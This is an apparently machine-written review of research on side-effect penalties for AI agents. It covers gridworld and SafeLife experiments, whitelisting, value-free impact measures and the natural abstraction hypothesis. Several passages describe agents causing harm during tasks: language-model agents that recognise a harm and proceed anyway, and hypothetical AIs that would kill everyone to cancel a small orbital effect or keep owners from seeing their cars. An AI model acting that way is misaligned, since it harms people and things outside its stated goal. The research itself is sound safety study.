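Here M is the current model, p is the success rate at a goal, q is the estimated validity of the proposal, c is its cost, and λ is the weight on cost. The sum covers sampled goals that the agent cannot yet achieve and that σ might make achievable. The Curator rejects proposals with a score of zero or less, and later removes concepts that turn out to be unreliable, redundant or useful only for a narrow task. In the tests, this produced smaller libraries of concepts that transferred to new tasks better than the alternatives did.

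If the language model proposes adding microbes to the robot's model and no sample goal depends on them, the sum is zero and the score is −λc, so the Curator rejects the proposal. If the goals include "live fish in the pond at the end", and knowing about microbes raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.9, the score for a proposal that is certain to be valid is 0.7 − λc, and the Curator probably accepts it. The concept of microbes is available in both cases, but the agent would keep it only when one of its goals needs it, because the score doesn't include any benefit from protecting things outside those goals.

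### Gridworlds with a perfect simulator

The best-known experiments on side-effect penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and use small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in several gridworlds, with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. The gridworlds included the sushi and vase worlds and one like Turner and colleagues' crate world, where a box can get stuck in a corner.

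The table gives results for relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99, counting only losses. A score of 1 means the agent did the task safely, and 0 means it did what the test was designed to catch.

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
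| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two cases, a badly chosen baseline led to worse behaviour than no penalty. The simpler measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, because any push there is irreversible.

These experiments compare penalty designs well, but they can't show whether a penalty detects harm to things the agent's world model leaves out. The harm was missing only from the agent's reward. The sushi, vase and box were all part of the state the agent received, and a perfect model of the environment calculated what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

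The experimenters also tried eight penalty weights in each world and reported the one with the best average performance, using a score that already counted the harm. A designer who doesn't know about the microbes has no such score, so they could not tune the weight this way.

The way the agent estimated reachability does resemble a gap in a model. It relied on the transitions it had experienced and treated any state it had never found a route to as unreachable, so destroying access to such a state would add nothing to the penalty. This caused no visible problems in worlds small enough to explore thoroughly, but a robot in a real building will never visit most of the states it could reach.

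### SafeLife

The SafeLife environments are much larger and less predictable. They build on the Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to the number of its living neighbours. An agent earns points for creating patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward. In some levels, "spawners" keep producing yellow patterns at random.

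*SafeLife 1.0* tested a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state, apart from the agent and its goals. The researchers measured damage separately, by comparing the arrangement of cells after the agent acted with the arrangement if it had done nothing. They ran 100 fixed levels of each type ten times each. The table shows average results for removing red patterns.

| Level | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
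|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced damage and made task performance only slightly worse. But when spawners were present, a penalty of 0.5 increased damage to yellow patterns about tenfold. The true increase is larger, because the damage measure is about 0.1 even when no agent interferes. At a penalty of 1.5, damage was low only because the agent did almost nothing.

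The increase depended on the task. When the agent had to create patterns in levels with spawners, damage to yellow patterns stayed at about 0.1 for penalties up to 1.0. In a third kind of level, the agent only had to find an exit past moving green patterns. A penalty of 0.2 cut its success rate from 64% to 3.4%, and average damage to the green patterns went from 0.62 to 0.75, though the results varied widely between levels.

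This came from the starting-state baseline, which treats every new yellow cell as something to undo. No variable was missing, since the penalty counted the yellow cells like any others. SafeLife shows that a penalty can increase the damage to an object even when it has complete information about that object.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* addressed the question of learned models more directly. The agent saw a window of 25 × 25 cells. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps to train an encoder that reduced each observation to one number, which supplied the agent's auxiliary goal. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how well the agent could achieve that goal from different situations. The attainable utility penalty applied for the rest of training.

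| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |

Side effects here are damage to green patterns. In two of the tasks without spawners, the agent did less damage under the simple penalty on changed cells than under this penalty, but it also earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, the agent under the simple penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

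This is good evidence that a penalty can protect objects nobody has listed. The task reward ignored green cells, and nobody chose the auxiliary goal with them in mind. The reward figures also rule out the possibility that the agent did less damage only because it did less work. The researchers suspect that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together here too, so a penalty based on even one arbitrary goal can detect a loss of ability.

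However, the green cells were always visible, including in the images that trained the encoder, so the estimate of the agent's ability could depend on them. A living green cell also affects whether its neighbours live or die, so destroying one usually affects cells of other colours, whereas solvent in a pond may have no visible effects.

The researchers also varied the size of the encoder from 1 number to 64. In most settings, larger encoders, which can describe the world in more detail, led to more side effects. The researchers attribute this to the agent having more trouble learning to estimate its ability to achieve the more complicated goals. The result shows that a learned penalty can get worse as its description of the world gets richer, though not that detail is harmful in itself. When they replaced the encoder with a random formula, the penalty worked well in the levels with spawners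 and had little effect elsewhere.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Agents built on language models are now much more capable than these gridworld agents, and they probably omit different things. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about microbes, solvents and ponds, so it is unlikely to lack a concept of the harm. It may still lack information about the specific case, or leave that information out of the record it uses for planning.

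The 2026 results described earlier fit this. The agents in *SEAM* mostly either didn't look for the harm or recognised it and went ahead, and in *The Helpful Agent Problem* the experimenters chose the harm to penalise. These studies show that language-model agents cause side effects for reasons other than missing concepts, but not what a general penalty would do when the concept is missing.

A missing rule about a tool is closer to the pond example. An agent's world model may represent files and programs but still predict the same result for a deletion that breaks another team's program as for one that doesn't, so both deletions get the same penalty.

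### A test that withholds a variable

None of the above experiments on general penalties removes a variable from the penalty's model and then measures harm to what that variable represented. Saisubramanian and colleagues came closest by deleting floor surfaces and puddles from their agents' models, but those agents learned from reports of harm. An equivalent test for a penalty on change would be fairly simple, and SafeLife already has most of what the test needs.

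Researchers could train three groups of agents on the same levels: one with no penalty, one with the usual attainable utility penalty, and one with an altered version of that penalty. In the third group, the encoder and the network that estimates ability would receive images with every green cell replaced by an empty one. The part of the agent that chooses its movements would still see the green cells, so any difference in damage between the second and third groups would come from the change to the penalty, not from agents failing to see the cells as they move. The simulator would record the true damage in all three groups.

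If H is the average damage, the share of protection that survives is:

(H without penalty − H with green cells withheld) / (H without penalty − H with the full penalty)

Suppose agents damage 10 green patterns per level without a penalty, 4 with the full penalty, and 9 with green cells withheld. With green cells withheld, the penalty keeps (10 − 9) / (10 − 4), or one sixth, of its protective effect. The comparison should use agents with similar task performance, because a large enough penalty protects everything by stopping the agent from moving. A control group with a similar-sized penalty on something irrelevant would show how much of the protection comes from general caution.

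The test should also vary the strength of the trace. In some levels, walls could separate the green patterns from all other living cells, so that destroying them changes nothing visible to the penalty's networks. The equal-penalty result predicts no protection there beyond general caution. In other levels, the green patterns could touch grey ones that remain visible. If protection returned as contact increased, that would support the view that serious harms show up in other variables or in lost abilities, and would show how strong the connection has to be.

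Deleting a variable by hand doesn't show which variables a model would drop during training. To find out, researchers could train one model to predict task reward and another to predict images, then train a simple classifier to identify the state of the green patterns from each model's internal representation. If the classifier failed on a model and the penalty based on that model also failed, training had probably removed the information about the patterns that the penalty required. If the classifier succeeded but the penalty failed, the information was present and the problem was how the penalty used it.

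Researchers could run a similar test on language-model agents. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* already hides groups of fields from an agent's record of its situation, but measures only task success. Researchers could hide a field describing another team's files from the agent, penalize it for changes to its record in general, and have a separate program count the files the agent damages.

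## Who or what decides which differences count as side effects?

Even if a model included the microbes, the pond's colour, the water level and the mud on the robot's wheels, the designer would still have to decide which changes to them the penalty counts, and how heavily. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a general rule can settle this without drawing on what people value.

### The case for leaving values out

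In 2018, Turner argued that an impact measure should be "value-agnostic", one of a list of requirements he later dropped. He reasoned that people most need a side-effect penalty when an AI has learned the wrong values, and that a penalty based on those values would probably be wrong too.

Suppose value learning fails in 10% of AI systems and a value-free penalty independently fails in 20%. Both then fail in 2% of systems. A penalty that relied on the learned values might work perfectly whenever those values were right, but it would fail whenever they were wrong, so both would fail in 10% of systems.

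Turner also thought that a reliable value-based measure would be as hard to build as an aligned AI. If the measure could distinguish good changes from bad ones, a designer could have an agent maximize the good ones and would not need a separate penalty.

Yudkowsky's hope that "few side effects" has a simpler core than "no bad effects" supports the same position. A general rule to disturb little would also cover anything an AI later became able to affect.

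But Yudkowsky also doubts that such a rule can avoid values. Suppose people ask an AI to paint all cars pink. Car owners will notice the colour, and the AI shouldn't try to prevent that. But if it uses pink nanomachines, it should prevent them from replicating after the cars are finished. A penalty that exempts every consequence of the finished task would allow the replication, while one that exempts nothing would give the AI a reason to stop people from seeing their cars. Exempting only the acceptable consequences requires judging which ones are acceptable.

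Yudkowsky considers a value-free alternative, which is to exempt whatever most ways of doing the task have in common. If the task is to paint a car pink, the rule would exempt the owner noticing, which almost any method causes, but not leaving replicating machines behind, which very few do. His counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, which people would want to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity rather than aim for the amount typical of a shutdown. The rule could also fail at the pond. If eight of the ten ways the robot knows to empty a bucket put solvent in the water, the rule would exempt the death of the microbes as a typical consequence of emptying buckets.

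### Planetary orbits

In Armstrong's best-known example against value-free measures, an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance. Within a billion years, the planets' orbits will differ significantly from what they would have been, and the AI can estimate by how much. Measured by displaced mass, this is a larger effect than killing every human, which is why Naiff and Goel object to measures based on large physical objects.

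Eight billion people weigh about 500 billion kilograms, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. If impact is mass times distance, killing everyone and moving each body 1,000 kilometres has the same impact as moving the Earth by 80 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. An AI could therefore reduce its penalty by cancelling its effect on the orbits, even if it killed everyone in the process.

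A designer could repair the formula in several ways. She could ignore effects more than a century in the future, but then the penalty would not cover nuclear waste that starts leaking after that. She could divide by each object's mass, so that moving the Earth one metre counts the same as moving a pebble one metre, but then moving a person also counts the same as moving a pebble. Neither formula mentions human values, but she would still need her own values to see that the second is unacceptable.

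Armstrong concludes from cases like this that a powerful AI needs a good understanding of human values from the start. He reasons that such an AI can't avoid affecting the world, so all its decisions trade some effects against others, and people's values determine which effects are large or dangerous. For example, if it used nanobots for its task, it would have to decide afterwards which people, if any, could have them.

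A commenter accepted the premise but thought the conclusion too strong, arguing that any capable AI will know a good deal about human values. It can handle many hard choices as a conscientious personal assistant would, by explaining the options and asking, which requires far less than a complete account of what people value. But the AI must first notice that there is a choice to explain, and the robot with two variables does not.

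*best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* takes a similar middle position in its answer about how to keep air molecules from dominating the penalty. It warns that an agent unable to perceive the molecules may not perceive poisonous gas in a room either. It suggests that no measure can be both useful and truly value-free, but argues that a measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of human values. It cites RLSP, a method that learns something like an impact measure from the starting state alone. An intact vase in a busy room is some evidence that the people there have been careful with it. Live microbes in a pond are much weaker evidence of human care, because nobody had to look after them, and the robot cannot see them anyway.

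A less hopeful answer in the thread is that an impact measure will probably need a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good different worlds are. If so, designers who had that representation could teach the AI human values directly and do without the penalty. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in the thread, thinks it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things.

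Turner stopped looking for a measure that ignores values completely. His later post *Value Impact* argues that even "objective" impact is objective only with respect to an agent's values, and that it does not affect everyone everywhere.

### Whitelisting

Turner had earlier tried listing permitted changes instead of harms. He called this *whitelisting* in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), which he published online as TurnTrout. The designer gives the agent examples, such as videos, of acceptable changes, and the agent is penalized for all others.

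The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns each object a probability of belonging to each class, such as "vase" or "shards". When an action moves probability from one class to another and that change is not on the whitelist, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is shards. After the agent knocks the object over, the two probabilities swap. The penalty is then proportional to 0.9, the probability that moved from "vase" to "shards". Each whitelist entry applies in only one direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase would not exempt this change.

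Turner compared an ordinary agent with one that had a whitelist in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking things. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the whitelist finished every world without a side effect, as long as the simulated sensor noise was reasonable.

For changes from one class to another, an incomplete whitelist makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous, which is an advantage over a list of harms. Changes within a class are not penalized. If the robot's classes are "bucket" and "pond", a pond that turns green or whose microbes die is still a pond. The penalty for pouring is therefore zero even if the model predicts a 0.3 chance of the water turning green, so whitelisting detects less here than a simple count of changed variables. In effect, the designer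 has permitted all changes within a class without reviewing them.

The designer could split "pond" into "clear pond" and "green pond", which would raise the penalty to 0.3. Splitting it into "living pond" and "dead pond" would raise it to 1. But more classes mean more changes to approve. Ten classes allow 90 changes from one class to another, and a thousand allow 999,000, most of them presumably harmless. Turner suggests the agent could ask permission for a change when avoiding it would rule out many otherwise good plans. The designer then wouldn't have to review all 999,000 changes, but the agent still couldn't ask about a change within a class.

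Turner acknowledges these limits. He assumes that the ontology describes most harms at least indirectly, as when pollution later damages objects that do have a class. His counterexample is an agent that erases a hard drive with a powerful magnet. The drive is still classified as a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. He also describes a whitelist that discourages breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent comes to see the floor as many separate tiles, it can remove them without a penalty. Because the method treats small shifts in the agent's beliefs as possible sensor noise, it may also fail to penalize a harm that happens slowly enough.

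A second version replaces the classes with a learned numerical description of each object. The penalty is the distance between the observed change and the nearest permitted one. This removes the sharp boundaries between classes, but the distance depends on what information the description keeps. Turner did not see how even this version could sensibly represent the data on a drive.

### When the gap is in the goal

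Designers choose the object classes in a hand-built whitelist. In a learned planning model, the training data largely determine the vocabulary, which may include things the person giving the robot its goal has never considered.

People have usually written a planning model and its goal together, so the two tend to match. Klassen and colleagues argue that they could stop matching when models are learned. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not think of the vase in the way, whereas building the model by hand might have forced them to. They may not know that the model has a fluent for vases, or they may misunderstand the fluent, for instance by misjudging how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the robot to fill in the unstated parts of a request with common sense, as a person would.

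A value-free penalty works best in these cases, because the model already has the information that the goal leaves out. If the robot's model, learned from pond surveys, had a fluent for live microbes, the penalty could count their deaths even if the pond's owner had never heard of them. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning algorithms to find vocabularies rich enough to describe possible side effects as well as the goals people are likely to state.

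A rich vocabulary is not enough, though, if the penalty gives every fluent the same weight. Suppose the robot has to leave a door open, a light on and a shelf full to store the solvent. This changes three fluents. Pouring the solvent into the pond changes an expected 1.3 fluents, 1 for the dead microbes and 0.3 for the possible green water. A planner that minimizes changed fluents then pours the solvent, even though its model represents the microbes. If the model had learned a separate fluent for each of six microbe species, pouring would change 6.3 fluents and the planner would store the solvent instead. The planner's choice therefore depends on how many fluents the model happened to learn for the microbes from its training data.

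Klassen and colleagues also describe planners that count how many goals other agents could no longer reach. In the leaking truck example, this gives the robot a reason to clean a few squares of oil so that the animals can pass. The count helps identify harmful effects, and a door left open would rarely be one. But the planner needs a list of goals that others might have. The researchers wrote theirs by hand and suggest learning such lists from data, together with general knowledge of people's preferences and social norms. The method therefore still depends on values, in the fairly undemanding form of a list of things somebody might want to do.

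They also suggest that the planner could produce several quite different plans and let a person pick one, since she may know about effects that the model cannot represent. The pond's owner, shown a plan that uses the drain and a plan that uses the store, might choose the store because she knows where the drain leads. This could protect the microbes even though the model has no variable for them, but it takes her time for every task.

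### Agreeing on what is large

Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact has to come from people, but they think it is easier to learn than a full set of values. The agent needs an accurate measure only for actions with small impacts, because those are the ones it will take. For large impacts, it only needs to know that they are large. Overestimates also do less damage than underestimates, since they make the agent less useful but not less safe.

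People may also agree more about impact than about value. Naiff and Goel say that Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful, though not equally desirable. One proposal in the pessimism thread is to collect such judgements as training data by asking people how different two scenarios are instead of which is better.

This argument works well for the invasion of Poland because everyone involved cared about the outcome. If one person values a change at +10 and another at −10, they disagree about whether it is good but agree that its size is 10. If the second person values it at 0, they also disagree about its size. This can happen with the pond, where a biologist may consider the death of the microbes a serious loss while the owner may not even consider it an event. Disputes about animals, embryos or sacred places are often similar, because people disagree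 about whether the thing affected matters at all.

For such disagreements, Naiff and Goel suggest treating an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. If the biologist rates the harm at 8 and two other people rate it at 0, the rule uses the maximum, 8, rather than the average, about 2.7, so one informed person is enough to protect the pond. But the rule becomes very restrictive in a large population. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of rating a harmless act as serious. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does so is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%. The rule also misses the harm if nobody knows about the microbes, because the maximum is still 0.

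Proxy features, like the moon in Naiff and Goel's example, could help in that last case. A proxy does not have to match exactly what people care about, and it sometimes protects more than its designer intended. Suppose the microbes produce oxygen that the fish need. The owner asks the robot to protect the fish, so the designer adds a variable for oxygen. If the model predicts that pouring solvent will lower the oxygen, the penalty responds to the death of the microbes, even though neither the owner nor the designer had microbes in mind. But the microbes are protected only because the owner cares about the fish, which depend on them.

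### Natural abstractions

Under one proposal, Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, nobody would have to choose the variables. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some coarse descriptions much more useful than others, so very different learners end up using the same ones. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online explanation, divides it into three claims: the information about a system that is relevant far away is much simpler than the system itself; these simple summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and many kinds of mind will converge on them.

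In the standard example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but quantities such as its temperature and pressure are usually enough to predict its effect on something across the room. In one example from Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the strongest pattern of correlation is nearly 5,000 times as strong as the next, so a single summary captures almost everything that matters at a distance.

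If the hypothesis is right, a penalty could count only changes in natural variables, so molecular detail wouldn't saturate it. The designer also wouldn't have to teach the AI which variables people use, because the AI would already use them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

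- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Any hidden variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition determines Alice's Λ, because it must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

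Suppose X₁ and X₂ are water samples from opposite ends of the pond, examined under a microscope. Either sample shows whether the microbes are alive. If the samples are otherwise unrelated, "microbes alive" is a natural latent, and any agent that predicts both samples through a mediating variable has to represent it in some form.

The robot has no microscope. If it sees only the colour of the water at each end, the redundancy condition fails. Suppose the microbes have died in half of all ponds, and the water turns green in 30% of the ponds where they died and in no others. Before looking, an observer's uncertainty about whether the microbes have died is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. After seeing the colour, it is still 0.83 bits on average. The theorem then does not guarantee that the robot represents the microbes. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent doesn't always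 exist.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, illustrates the dependence on observations with two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first learned the concept "blue", most people would not count this against the hypothesis, because the cameras explain the difference. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but a penalty still has the same problem, since an AI and a biologist may also observe different things and so learn different concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a longer review of Wentworth's programme, also criticizes its progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Critics complained that nearly two years after its announcement, the programme still had no major empirical tests.

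### The evidence for convergence

Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognize. Researchers can also combine parts of different networks successfully, which would be surprising if the networks represented the world in unrelated ways.

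They also cite work behind the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable AI models converge on a common representation of reality. Researchers test it by giving two models the same items and measuring whether both place the same items close together. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size inflates many of the resulting similarity scores. Wider models look more alike by chance, and so do deeper ones, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

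Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores arise by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still represented the same items as neighbours, but at different distances. This matters for a penalty because two models could both represent a pond with dead microbes as the nearest thing to a pond with live ones, yet differ on whether the change is large or small.

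The result is not settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the selection of the best pair of layers can itself remove the signs of overall convergence, so they regard the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of neighbours and of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because models may share only a statistical picture of whatever produced their data. This possibility is more worrying for a side-effect penalty, since models trained on similar data could then share the same omissions.

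### Rare and unfamiliar harms

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this worry. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the better models represented matter in similar ways. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, which contained little information. By some measures of overall structure, their representations were more alike for the unfamiliar inputs than for the familiar ones. So models can have similar representations without having found the right variables. If several models represented a new kind of pollution identically, they might all be failing to distinguish it from clean water.

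The evidence on rare concepts is more indirect. It comes from *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on a small language model. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that hardly ever reappeared were also rarer, active 0.18% of the time compared with 0.44% for the stable features.

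Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and as a group they covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run. The information was probably there each time, but the tool divided it up differently, so these results don't show that networks lose rare concepts. A penalty that counted changed features could still produce a different result after every training run.

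A natural abstraction keeps only the information about a system that is relevant far from it. The death of microbes in one pond may be relevant only in that pond. If so, a penalty on changes in natural variables would miss such local harms, as would a penalty on a list of coarse variables.

Convergence would help a designer who is willing to use human values. If the AI already has a concept of microbes that matches the biologist's, the designer can ask it to protect them in one sentence, without teaching it what they are. But an AI that converges on the same variables as humans may still weight them differently. The orbits of the planets are about as natural as an abstraction can be, since they stay relevant across enormous distances and for billions of years, yet an AI that had learned them perfectly could still count a small change in them as worse than the death of everyone on Earth.
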